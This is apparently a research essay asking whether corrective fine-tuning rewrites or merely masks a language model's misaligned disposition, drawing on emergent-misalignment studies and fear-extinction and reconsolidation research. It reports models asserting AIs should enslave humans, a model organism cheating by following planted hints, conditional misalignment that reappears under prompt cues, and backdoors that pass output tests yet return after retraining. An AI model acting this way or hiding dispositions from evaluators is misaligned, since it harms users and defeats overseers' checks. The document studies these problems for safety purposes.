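# Can corrective training rewrite a model's misaligned disposition instead of overlaying it? The evidence from memory reconsolidation and from trained models

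## The question, and how overlaying can be told from rewriting

Corrective training is further training meant to remove an unwanted behaviour from a language model. It often stops the behaviour from showing up in tests, but the tendency behind it may or may not have changed. Neuroscientists have disputed a similar question about learned fear for more than twenty years, and some hold that a stored memory can change only after it is recalled.

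In a well-studied case, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no warning. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, asserting for example that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

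The finding first circulated as a preprint in February 2025, and by June researchers at OpenAI had an apparent fix. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), they took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it again on secure code. During this training, a second language model graded GPT-4o's answers to open-ended questions. After 30 training steps, or 120 examples, the share of misaligned answers was 0%.

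The model now passes. The 120 examples may have undone the tendency that the insecure code created, or they may have taught the model to answer well in the situations that the graders check and left the tendency in place elsewhere. The speed of the repair does not settle the matter, partly because speed depends on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) put Qwen2.5-14B through alternating rounds of bad and good advice. The misaligned model recovered within 40 examples and then seemed to withstand a second round of bad data. However, the good financial answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the experimenters evened out the data, they could misalign the recovered model again.

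A model's disposition is its tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, whether or not the tendency shows in a given test. Corrective training overlays a disposition if new learning masks it but leaves it stored, so that it can return. Training rewrites the disposition if it changes what is stored, so that no cue or small amount of retraining brings the behaviour back unusually easily. The two are hard to tell apart, largely because it is hard to judge what counts as unusually easy.

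### Training terms

A language model generates text by calculating with its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a finished model by training it on a smaller, new body of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts and the answers they want, and each step shifts the weights to make those answers more probable. The insecure-code training and the secure-code repair were both supervised fine-tuning.

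In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers instead of copying supplied ones, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it on a model that cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. The model produced four answers to each question, and each answer earned +1 for the correct option or −1 for the option in the hint.

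That cheating model is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to show a particular misbehaviour so they can study it. To make it, He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,000 questions and put a false hint before 80% of them, such as a line attributing the wrong option to a senior researcher at MIT. Such models are artificial, but their makers know exactly what training they added. They also still have the model from before that training, which matters a lot for interpreting relapse.

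Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Training on insecure code, bad medical advice or risky financial advice produces it. OpenAI also produced it through reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong information. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it explicitly, for example for teaching, similar misalignment did not appear on their standard questions. They suggest that the intent a model attributes to the assistant in the examples matters more than the code.

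### Fear terms

Fear conditioning pairs a neutral cue, such as a tone or a coloured light, with something unpleasant, usually a mild electric shock, until the cue alone produces fear. Experimenters measure the fear by freezing in rodents and by sweating or startle in people. In the usual human version, a second cue never comes with a shock and serves as the comparison (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*).

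In extinction, experimenters repeatedly present the cue without the shock, and the fear fades. This is the laboratory model of exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear in safety. Most researchers think the fear fades mainly through new learning rather than forgetting. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents*, for example, explains that the animal acquires a second memory, that the cue is now safe, which interferes with the expression of the first. The main evidence is that the fear can return without any new pairing of cue and shock. However, *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* cites data suggesting that some erasure also occurs, so overlay and rewriting may be two ends of a scale, with real cases somewhere between them.

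Reconsolidation is the proposed process by which a stored memory becomes changeable when it is reactivated, or called up for use, and must then be stabilised again. If the process works as proposed, new information that arrives while the memory is changeable could alter the memory itself, and extinction at that moment might weaken the fear, whereas ordinary extinction only competes with it. *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (2025), a survey of memory in people and in AI systems, also lists enhancement and distortion as possible results, so calling up a bad memory could leave it stronger.

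### Two kinds of change in psychotherapy

The contrast between overlaying and rewriting goes back to a distinction that Ecker and Toomey drew in a 2008 account of coherence therapy. They described "counteractive" change as one in which a client builds new ways of construing the world, and new brain circuits, that compete with the ones producing the symptom. The old ones stay in place, and relapse remains possible. In "transformative" change, the constructs and circuits that produce the symptom permanently disappear. Ecker and Toomey proposed that coherence therapy achieves transformative change through reconsolidation.

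This is a hypothesis about how a therapy works, not an established finding. Advocates of the therapy proposed it, and its clinical support rests heavily on therapists' reports that symptoms stopped and did not return. The Alignment Forum's *Memory Reconsolidation*, a short encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for AI safety research, also describes the role of reconsolidation in therapy as speculation.

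Even if relapse is the mark of counteractive change, its absence does not prove that a change was transformative. A patient who never meets the right trigger will not relapse after either kind of change, and the same is true of a corrected model that faces only ordinary questions. How strongly the absence of relapse supports transformative change depends on how hard someone has tried to bring the old response back.

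### Four ways to bring a behaviour back

Researchers on fear have standard methods of trying. Each has a rough counterpart for a corrected model.

| Test after a fear has been extinguished | Nearest test on a corrected model |
|---|---|
| Renewal: present the cue in a different context from that of extinction | Ask ordinary questions in a prompt that contains cues from the bad training data |
| Reinstatement: give the shock alone as a reminder, then present the cue | Train on a small dose of the bad data, then ask ordinary questions |
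| Reacquisition: pair cue and shock again and see how fast the fear returns | Train on the bad data and count the examples needed to restore the behaviour |
| Spontaneous recovery: let time pass, usually a day, then present the cue | Train further on unrelated data, then ask ordinary questions |

The first pair fits best. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) describes a rat's context as the spacing of the bars on the floor, the walls and the smell of the chamber. In the simplest design, the rat learns the fear in one chamber, undergoes extinction in a second and returns to the first for the test, and renewal is strong. Renewal is weak, and sometimes absent, when learning and extinction share a chamber and only the test is elsewhere. For a model, a prompt that resembles the bad data is the equivalent of returning to the first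 chamber.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, built such prompts for models that had learned from insecure code. They kept the questions the same but used the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, to tell the model to fill in a template and answer as a Python string. Misbehaviour that appears only with such cues is called conditional misalignment, and they found some even after 10,000 corrective examples. Testing with cues changes no weights, so any misbehaviour it reveals was already there. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the misbehaviour is gone, because nobody can try every prompt.

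The second and third pairs are both relearning tests. He et al. ran them by retraining corrected models on the original bad data, up to 18,000 examples of insecure code, and measuring the misbehaviour as the number of examples grew. They call this "reactivation", which can be confusing because in neuroscience the word means retrieving a memory, not relapsing.

Retraining a model on a small dose of bad data matches reinstatement only loosely. A reminder shock comes without the cue, but bad data contains the prompts and the bad answers together, so it is more like a few new pairings of cue and shock. In practice, the two relearning tests are the same test at a low and a high dose. Both also require the groups being compared to start from the same baseline. *The effect of gradual extinction training* reports a failed attempt to compare reacquisition in people after different kinds of extinction.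 It failed because some groups had not fully lost the fear before the test began. The same problem arises when two corrected models start with different rates of misbehaviour.

The last pair is weak because stored weights do not change with time, whereas fear after extinction does return with time alone. Anderson and colleagues note that the psychologist Mark Bouton treated the passing of time as one more change of context. Paskewitz and colleagues suggest instead that the safety learning decays. Further training on unrelated data could resemble either process, but unlike waiting, it alters the weights directly. In one test, He and colleagues gave corrected models 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. That training barely changed misalignment in the insecure-code model, but training on more insecure code brought it back after some corrective methods, so a model can evidently pass one of the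 four tests and fail another.

Animal researchers deal with such disagreements by running several tests on the same treatment. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, a study in mice, used spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement together and took a return of fear as a sign that the treatment was incomplete. This is easier with models because an experimenter can copy the corrected weights and run every test on a fresh copy, whereas each test on a mouse is a new experience that may affect the next one.

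### How fast is unusually fast?

Any model will misbehave after enough bad training, so the return of the behaviour in a relearning test means little unless the corrected model is compared with one that never had the behaviour. If the corrected model relearns the behaviour much faster than the other model learns it, some of the old learning survived.

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, show the value of this comparison in image-recognition networks. The networks had a backdoor, meaning that a hidden trigger in a picture made them give a wrong label. Editing one layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. In one experiment, they then trained the edited network for a single step on 120 clean images and 8 images with the trigger, and the backdoor came back. After the same step, the success rate stayed near zero in a network that had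 never had the backdoor, which shows that the editing had hidden the backdoor rather than removed it.

They also prove a general limit on scores based only on outputs. For any network, one can construct another that gives exactly the same output for every input, while one of its hidden layers still holds everything the original had learned, attached to the output by connections of zero strength. No output-based score can tell the two apart. The construction shows that hidden learning is possible, but not how often ordinary corrective training leaves it behind. The proof does not apply to relearning tests, because they measure outputs after the weights have changed. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that certifying a language model requires examining its weights, the rule that updates them, or its behaviour after an update.

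Training may normally leave some trace of the behaviour it removes. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reports a "rehearsal priming effect", in which a model that was trained in aligned behaviour and then lost it through later training regains it faster the second time. The effect appeared in experiments on safety training, emergent misalignment and the positive or negative tone of text. If bad behaviour leaves traces in the same way, we should expect overlay by default, and evidence for rewriting would have to show that the corrected model relearns the bad behaviour about as slowly as a model that never misbehaved learns it.

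### The hypothesis

If the reconsolidation idea carries over from brains to models, the same corrective update should change a disposition more durably when the misaligned behaviour is active than when it is not.

A fair test would start from two copies of one misaligned model. Both receive the same corrective answers for the same number of steps, and both end at the same low rate of misbehaviour on ordinary questions. Only in the first copy is the misbehaviour already under way when each correction comes, for instance because the training text opens with part of a harmful answer. Both then take the tests in the table. If the hypothesis is right, the first copy will need more bad examples before the misbehaviour returns. A larger immediate drop in misbehaviour would not confirm the hypothesis.

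An experimenter can hold the corrective material and the amount of training equal, but not the exact changes to the weights. Training computes each change from the text and from the model's internal response to it, so a correction in the middle of a harmful answer never changes the weights in exactly the same way as one that follows an innocent question.

"Active" also needs a restriction. In the fear experiments, extinction follows the reminder after an interval, during which the animal's brain remains in whatever state the reminder produced. A language model keeps no such state between separate prompts, so a harmful answer in one prompt has no effect on a correction computed from another unless training has changed the weights in the meantime. The reminder therefore has to be part of the text from which training computes the correction. Even a clear positive result would not show that models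 have anything like the destabilisation that neuroscientists propose for memories, since corrections might last longer simply because the training covered more of the situations in which the behaviour arises.

Searches of the literature up to early December 2026 found no experiment that tests this hypothesis on a language model's weights under the name of reconsolidation. The word is used in AI research with other meanings. *ZenBrain* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents with a "ReconsolidationEngine", which uses the mismatch between a retrieved record and new information to decide whether to confirm the record, edit it, merge the two or store a new episode. The records are stored outside the model, and its weights don't change. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) is about removing learned information from models, but it cites retrieval-extinction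 (a reminder followed after a short interval by extinction) only as an analogy for its own method.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) comes close to testing the hypothesis. Epifano repaired a model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Brief training on corrected medical answers lowered its misalignment rate by 12.5 percentage points more than training on the same amount of general chat data. Corrections on the prompts that had carried the bad advice did no better than corrections on other medical prompts, with a difference of 0.1 points. The misbehaviour was broad, so the other medical prompts may have called it up as strongly as the original ones, leaving the original prompts with no advantage. The comparison also covers only how much misalignment remained after the repair, whereas the hypothesis is about how easily it comes back.

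## Theory: when a correction changes old learning and when it adds new learning

Fear can return after extinction, which the simplest theory of conditioning cannot explain. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 represents the strength of the link between a tone and a shock as a single number. Each trial changes the number by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the difference between the shock the animal expected and the shock it received. Shocks raise the number, and tones without shocks lower it back to zero, so extinction should rewrite the fear and leave nothing to return. A better theory needs more than one number, and it has to explain when a prediction error changes the old learning and when it adds new learning beside it.

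### Latent causes

In *The computational nature of memory modification*, Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) suppose that an animal keeps one such number for each situation it thinks it has been in. They call these situations latent causes because the animal cannot observe them and has to infer them from events. When a tone comes without its shock, the animal weighs whether the old situation has produced a surprise or a new situation has begun. The surprise lowers the old number if the animal decides it is still in the old situation; otherwise, the animal starts a second number and the first stays the same.

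The model alternates between two calculations. One uses Bayes' rule to give each cause a probability, q, which depends on how likely the cause was before the trial and how well it predicts what happened. An old cause starts out more likely if the animal has credited many recent trials to it, since each past trial counts as 1 divided by the time since it occurred. A new cause always starts with a small fixed weight, which is 0.1 in the simulations. The other calculation changes the strength of the link between cue and shock under each cause:

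change in strength = learning rate × cue × q × (shock received − shock predicted)

As surprise increases, the last two factors change in opposite directions. The error to learn from grows, but q for the old cause falls because that cause predicted the trial badly. If the surprise is tiny, the animal has little to learn, and if it is huge, the animal learns about a new cause instead. The old memory changes most at an intermediate level of surprise, which Gershman and colleagues call a "sweet spot".

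### A worked example

A simplified version of the model quantifies the trade-off. Unlike the published model, it leaves out time, gives each cause a fixed shock rate and attributes each session to a single cause.

An animal has heard 10 tones, each followed by a shock. At the start of the next session, the old cause has a weight of 10, one for each trial, and a new cause has a weight of 1. Before seeing any evidence, the animal considers every shock rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so after s shocks and n omissions, the expected chance of another shock is (s + 1)/(s + n + 2). A shock-free trial therefore has a probability of 1/12 under the old cause and 1/2 under a new one.

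After one shock-free trial, the old cause scores 10 × 1/12 = 0.83 and the new cause scores 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. The probability of a new cause is 0.5/(0.83 + 0.5) = 0.375, so the animal will probably attribute the missing shock to the old cause. In longer sessions, the new cause becomes more probable than the old one.

| Shock-free trials in the session | Score of the old cause | Score of a new cause | Probability of a new cause | Expected fall in the old cause's shock rate |
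|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 1/12 = 0.83 | 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 10 × 1/78 = 0.13 | 1/3 | 0.72 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 10 × 1/364 = 0.03 | 1/4 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The last column is the probability of the old cause multiplied by how far its shock rate would fall if the whole session were attributed to it. Three omissions provide more evidence than one, but they revise the old memory less than half as much. Learning shifts from mostly revising the old memory after a small mismatch to creating a second memory after a long run of mismatches.

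By the same arithmetic, tapering the shocks might avoid the problem. Suppose the animal has a session with two shocks and one omission, then one with one shock and two omissions, then one with three omissions. If the animal has assigned each session to the old cause before the next begins, the probability of a new cause is 0.12 in the first session, 0.25 in the second and 0.47 in the third, compared with 0.90 for the abrupt change.

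### Why a reminder might help

Retrieval-extinction is hard to explain with most theories of learning. The reminder is a single tone without a shock, so it is identical to the first trial of ordinary extinction. The main difference is the length of the gap before the next trial, which is 10 to 60 minutes in retrieval-extinction.

Gershman and colleagues propose that the animal keeps revising its beliefs during the gap. The first revision slightly weakens the link between the old cause and the shock. The missing shock is then less surprising under the old cause, so that cause becomes more probable, and the next revision weakens the link further. By the time extinction resumes, the old cause fits shock-free tones well enough that the animal attributes them to it. In their simulations, fear did not recover after a gap of 3 time units. It did recover with no gap, which left too little time for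 revision, and with a gap of 100, which made a new cause more likely. Cochran and Cisler found a similar window with a related model in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* (2019).

These simulations reproduce the shape of the effect but not its timing. Twenty units stand for 24 hours, so the gap that worked is about three and a half hours and the long gap is five days. In the experiments, a gap of 6 hours was already too long. Gershman and colleagues also limited the animal to three passes because that number fitted the data best.

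In this theory, recall matters because it accompanies the animal's belief that the old situation has returned. The theory does not involve reconsolidation, since recall does not make anything unstable that must then be stabilised. This makes the theory easier to apply to language models. There would be no reason to expect a similar effect in them if reminders worked only through the chemistry of synapses, but a counterpart is at least conceivable if reminders work because the learner treats the correction as part of the old situation.

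The theory also implies that old memories and strong memories are hard to change. The passage of time makes an old memory's cause less likely. A strong memory creates a confident expectation of shock, so a missing shock is more surprising, which favours a new cause.

### Tests with gradual extinction

The prediction about tapering came before the full model. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, 2013) gave rats three pairings of a tone and a shock, and a day later played them 24 more tones. A standard group received no further shocks. A gradual group received shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so that shocks became rarer. A reverse group also received five, with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so that shocks became more frequent. No rat was shocked during the last nine tones. One experiment then tested for fear after 30 days, and another did so a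 day after two shocks without a tone.

| Time spent freezing during the tone | Standard | Gradual | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: end of extinction | 24% | 30% | 27% |
| Experiment 1: 30 days later | 28% | 22% | 34% |
| Experiment 2: end of extinction | 13% | 26% | 23% |
| Experiment 2: after two shocks alone | 54% | 32% | 56% |

The reverse group had as many shocks as the gradual group, but its fear still came back, so the benefit must come from the order of the shocks. The evidence is stronger for the test after reminder shocks than for the 30-day test, where the gradual and standard groups ended only 6 points apart. Tapering also had a short-term drawback, since the gradual group in Experiment 1 froze more than the standard group a day after extinction. *Corrigendum* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) removed one animal that had no data for the 30-day test, and the main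 result held.

Gershman and colleagues cite earlier work by Kehoe and White, who gradually lowered the intensity of the unpleasant stimulus in rabbits, instead of its frequency, and found that the response still recovered between sessions. However, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) had success with tapering intensity in rats, in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*. They trained the animals with a shock of 0.8 milliamps, paired the tone with shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps on the next three days, and then presented the tone alone. Across six experiments, the 46 rats that had the taper showed less spontaneous recovery than the 47 that had standard extinction. The difference was 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect.

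Each experiment had only about eight rats per group, and the advantage sometimes appeared only after a delay or only after a reminder shock. But exposure to weaker shocks alone does not explain the benefit, because the same weak shocks in scrambled order gave no protection, and neither did a jump straight from 0.8 to 0.1 milliamps.

Kennedy and colleagues also found conditions in which tapering backfired. When they moved the rats to a different chamber before the taper, or waited three weeks, the tapered rats recovered more fear than rats that had standard extinction. The rats probably took the taper for a new situation, so the weak shocks would have built a second fear memory instead of weakening the first. Cochran and Cisler's model did not predict this, because in their model a change of place or a delay does not create a new memory. The result fits Gershman and colleagues' version better,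 where anything unexpected counts as evidence for a new cause and old causes become less likely with time.

The evidence for gradual extinction in people is weak. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, paired a virtual spider with a blast of air to the neck in 31 volunteers. Those who had gradual extinction startled less after a reminder the next day, but they did no better on skin conductance or on their ratings of how likely another blast was. Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training*, point out that the difference in startle was already there at the end of extinction. They also describe three experiments by Quintero and colleagues, with 339 people in all, in which gradual extinction had no advantage. Their own comparison used the 2013 rat schedule and failed because some groups stayed afraid. The ratings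 of its 108 volunteers suggest that some of them worked out the pattern and were waiting for the next shock, so the method may suit rats better if they cannot spot the pattern.

### Erasure in the absence of the cue

Results from 2026 are harder for all latent-cause models to explain. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. They extinguished the response to tone A, then the response to tone B, and finally restored the original rule to see how fast the mice relearned it.

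Some mice heard only tone A, without reward. These mice relearned it within a few trials, which shows that the memory had survived. Other mice had unrewarded tone A trials alternating with tone B trials that still brought sugar water. They relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

A latent-cause model can explain this result if the rewards after tone B led the mice to infer that the old situation still held and revise the old memory. The next experiment was designed to rule out that explanation. A third group had five days of tone A without reward, followed by days with only tone B and its rewards. Their first five days matched those of the mice whose memory survived, so on a latent-cause account the old memory should have been safe from revision by then. These mice also relearned tone A slowly.

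Jeong and colleagues explain the result with a different kind of memory. They propose that a mouse stores how often a reward has been preceded by the tone, and updates that record only when a reward arrives. Playing the tone without a reward therefore leaves the record unchanged, while giving rewards without the tone weakens it. In a further experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons when tone B's rewards arrived protected the memory of tone A, as the theory predicts.

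The experiments used rewards, and a memory of shocks may behave differently. If the finding carries over, it counts against the idea that an old response must be active for its memory to change. The mice had stopped licking at tone A days earlier, and tone A was not playing when the memory of it faded.

### What a training step changes

For a language model, part of the question has an exact answer. Training works by gradient descent: each step calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then moves the weight in the direction that reduces it. For a single weight, the size of the change is

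learning rate × activity of the input × error at the output

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the input in place of the tone. The error is a prediction error in language models too. Huang and colleagues describe it, for supervised fine-tuning, as the difference between the model's probabilities for each possible next word and the target probabilities set by the training text. In deeper layers, the same product of input and error applies, but the error is passed back from the output.

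If the input is inactive, the product is zero and the weight does not change, however large the error. A correction therefore cannot change the weights that take a misaligned feature as input unless that feature is active at the time. This is the strongest argument for activating a misaligned behaviour before correcting it.

A network with one output shows how far the argument goes. Let the output be

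y = a·m + b·k

where m is 1 when the misaligned feature is active and 0 otherwise, and k is 1 when a cue is present that occurs only during correction, such as the layout of the corrective examples. An output of 1 means full misbehaviour and 0 means none. Earlier training has left a = 1 and b = 0, and the correction has a target of 0.

In the first case, the misaligned feature is inactive during correction, so m = 0 and k = 1. The output is already 0, so there is no error and a stays at 1. Corrective training on prompts where the model already behaves well therefore doesn't change this network.

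Now suppose the feature is active and the cue is present, so m = k = 1. The output is 1 and so is the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers a to 0.9 and b to −0.1. Both inputs are equally active, so the two weights fall by the same amount at every step, and training ends when they cancel out, at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The network now passes any test that includes the cue, but without the cue its output is 0.5. Training has rewritten half of the disposition and overlaid the other half with a second rule, which subtracts the remaining misbehaviour when the cue is present. More training of the same kind would change nothing, because the error is already zero.

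Mixing in trials where the misaligned feature is active and the cue is absent solves this problem. Only a = 0 and b = 0 give an output of 0 both with and without the cue, so training on both kinds of trial drives a to 0. The misaligned feature must therefore be active for training to change the weights that read it, but activity alone is not enough to rewrite the disposition. The correction must also occur without any cue whose weight could supply part of the correction.

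Real corrective data probably differs from ordinary use in many ways at once, which would make more of the correction an overlay. With n such cues, each as active as the misaligned feature, a ends at n/(n + 1). Nine cues would leave it at 0.9, and nearly all of the apparent correction would be overlay. If corrected models had learned a second rule of this kind, we would expect the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

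The example also shows how a relearning test can mislead. An experimenter could train two networks towards an output of 1, the corrected one (a = 0.5, b = −0.5) and one that never misbehaved (both weights at 0). Without the cue, the corrected network starts at 0.5, halfway to the target. With the cue, both networks start at 0 and rise at the same rate, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the disposition was gone. A relearning test should therefore leave out anything that was present only during the correction.

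Unlike the animal in the latent-cause model, the network would not benefit from tapering. If the target falls from 1 to 0 in small stages while the cue is present, the two weights still move together and still end at 0.5 and −0.5. The size of the surprise determines the outcome in the latent-cause model, but in this network only the accompanying cues matter. The rat experiments therefore don't directly support advising developers to correct a model gradually. Advice to vary the corrective data has a better basis. Huang and colleagues give a separate reason for varying it. In their analysis, fine-tuning on less diverse data narrows the model's range of answers, which makes the training easier to reverse.

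A language model differs from a network with two weights in two ways that affect the conclusion. Its features are usually patterns spread over many units that other features also use, so a correction can change some of the relevant weights even when the misaligned feature seems to be off. Training software also often includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step whether or not their inputs are active. Activity is therefore strictly necessary only under the plain rule. In practice, corrections act much more strongly on what is active.

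### Where the analogy with the brain breaks down

The review *How Fear Memory is Updated* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes reconsolidation as a process that needs new protein. It reports that a recalled memory is easier to modify from roughly half an hour to six hours after recall.

Ordinary training of a language model has no such window and no stabilisation step. Unless developers freeze the weights, every training step can change them, whether or not the model has just misbehaved. Activating a misaligned feature only makes the relevant weights part of that step's calculation, since they were already changeable.

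Some of the best-known evidence for reconsolidation therefore has no counterpart in a network. In animals, a drug that blocks protein synthesis can weaken a fear if given shortly after a reminder, even without corrective experience. The usual interpretation is that the drug stops the memory from stabilising again. A network has no such process to block, because recall doesn't change its weights unless an update follows. In an animal, by contrast, recall alone can strengthen a weak memory, as Gershman and colleagues note.

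Another difference is that older fears tend to resist change, while a weight carries no record of when training set it. Brains also seem to differ from the plain learning rule. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, mice lost the memory of tone A in sessions where tone A never sounded, but a gradient step in those sessions could not change weights whose only input is tone A.

The latent-cause account is less vulnerable to these objections than reconsolidation, since it requires neither proteins nor a window. However, ordinary training also lacks the account's central step, in which the learner judges whether the old situation still holds and directs the learning accordingly. The nearest equivalent in a language model is whatever features distinguish the corrective data from everything else. When these features are active, the model can learn part of the correction as a response to them, much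 as a learner can attribute new experiences to a new cause. This can happen because the features are present in the text, even if the model has inferred nothing about where the text came from.

### Conditioning within a single prompt

Language models also have a short-term memory that needs no training. Attention, which lets each word draw on earlier words in the prompt, can pick up an association and use it a few lines later. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) applied the classic conditioning procedures to this memory in small trained networks. The study does not cover the slow training of weights, so it bears on corrections that a user writes into a prompt, not on corrective training.

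The result depended on the type of attention. DeltaNet, one such design, keeps a single running summary of the associations so far and corrects it by the prediction error. Qiao proves that this rule is identical to Rescorla–Wagner. Extinction in such a memory unlearns the association, and Qiao proves that an extinguished response cannot come back by itself as long as the later cues are unrelated to the old one. When Qiao paired a cue with one outcome and then with another, the trained DeltaNet networks retained only 6.5% of the first association.

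Softmax attention, the standard type in language models, kept 67.6% of it. Extinction appeared to work far better with softmax, cutting the response by 94.2% compared with 13.9% for DeltaNet. But when Qiao restored the context of the original pairing, the softmax response rose again by 38.8% to 43.8%, an effect called renewal. Softmax attention retains every earlier word in the prompt, so the original pairing is still there when its context returns.

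## Animal experiments on reactivated memories

### A drug after a reminder

For a few hours after a rat learns to fear a tone, certain drugs or a seizure can wipe out the memory. Later, the same treatments do little because the memory has stabilized. Neuroscientists call this process consolidation, and they long assumed it happened only once for each memory.

A 1968 experiment suggested that reactivating a stored memory can make it vulnerable to disruption again. As *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes, Misanin and colleagues paired a burst of white noise with a foot shock and then passed a current through the animals' brains. The current disrupted the memory if it came immediately after the pairing but not if it came a day later, as the standard view predicted. But when the experimenters played the noise again just before applying the current a day later,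 the current did disrupt the memory.

Few researchers followed this up until Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) tested the idea again with a more precise tool in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*. They trained rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a footshock. A day later, they played the tone without the shock in an unfamiliar chamber to reactivate the memory. Immediately afterwards, they infused anisomycin, which stops cells making new proteins, into the part of the amygdala thought to store learned fear. When they played the tone again the next day, these rats showed far less fear than rats given an infusion without the drug.

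In the control conditions, rats given anisomycin without a reminder stayed afraid, so the drug had not simply damaged the amygdala. Rats given the drug six hours after a reminder also stayed afraid. The treatment worked on both day-old and 14-day-old memories. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* reports that the rats were still afraid four hours after the reminder and the drug, but that their fear had faded by 24 hours. This delay is expected if the drug spares the memory itself but stops it from stabilizing again.

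The rats' old fear weakened, so the drug did more than block what they learned during the reminder, for example that the new chamber was also dangerous. Blocking only that new learning would have left the old fear at full strength.

It is harder to rule out that the memory survived but the rats could no longer retrieve it. *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction* reports that anisomycin after a reminder prevented both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement of fear, which favours rewriting. But Bellfy and Kwapis (2020), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating*, note that memories lost to drugs of this kind sometimes come back with time. Because those memories return without retraining, the drugs cannot have erased them.

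### What is thought to happen at the synapse

Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, and learning strengthens some and weakens others. According to the reconsolidation account, a reminder makes the synapses that hold the memory unstable (destabilisation), and the neurons must then rebuild them (restabilisation).

The loosening seems to begin with the AMPA receptors, the proteins that pick up most of the incoming signal. At a stable synapse, most of them keep calcium out. After a reminder, the cell temporarily replaces some of these with a less stable type that lets calcium in. It also tags proteins at the synapse for destruction and breaks them down. Blocking the removal of the stable receptors also blocks the rise in tagging, so the exchange of receptors probably comes first. To restabilise the synapse, the cell makes new proteins, some of them in the branch of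 the neuron where the synapse sits. Anisomycin interferes with this protein production.

The best evidence that destabilisation is a separate step comes from giving two drugs together. If anisomycin harms a memory only because the synapse has already been destabilised, a second drug that blocks protein breakdown should protect the memory. Lee and colleagues found this in 2008, as Bellfy and Kwapis report, and other groups have repeated the result. *Activity Dependent Protein Degradation Is Critical for the Formation and Stability* applied the same test in the amygdala, giving rats one drug, the other or both after a brief reminder, and concluded that protein breakdown controls destabilisation. Blocking NMDA receptors, another route by which calcium enters the cell, also protects the memory from anisomycin.

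These experiments show that a reminder can make a memory vulnerable to disruption, but not that new information enters the old memory. The evidence for that is more ambiguous. In 2010, Jonathan Lee let rats get to know a chamber on one day and gave them a shock there on another. A drug that blocks protein breakdown, given after the shock, left them less afraid of the chamber the next day. Lee took this to mean that the rats had failed to add the shock to their existing memory of the chamber. However, protein breakdown also matters when a fear memory first forms, so the drug may just have stopped the rats from learning about the shock.

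Reconsolidation and consolidation need at least partly different proteins. Bellfy and Kwapis describe an experiment in which storing a memory for the first time required the protein BDNF but not Zif268, while restabilising it after a reminder required Zif268 but not BDNF. If the reminder had only led the animal to store a second, separate memory, we would expect storing it to require BDNF too.

### When a reminder fails to destabilise a memory

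Reminders often leave a memory stable, under circumstances that researchers call boundary conditions. The most important of these is predictability. In an experiment by Rossato and colleagues, rats explored two objects and a day later saw either the same two or one of them with a new object. Anisomycin after the second session damaged the memory only in rats that had seen a new object in that session. In fear conditioning, a reminder that repeats the original tone and shock in the original chamber does not make the memory vulnerable to disruption. The reminder that Nader and colleagues used was unpredictable in two ways, because they changed both the chamber and the outcome.

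A reminder can also be too short or too long. If it is very brief, the animal has little chance to notice that the shock is missing. If it goes on for many trials, it becomes extinction training, and a drug that blocks protein synthesis may then disrupt the new safety learning instead of the old fear. The same injection can therefore reduce or increase fear, depending on the length of the session before it. The effect also depends on where the drug acts, since anisomycin placed directly in the amygdala weakened fear both after a short reminder and after extinction.

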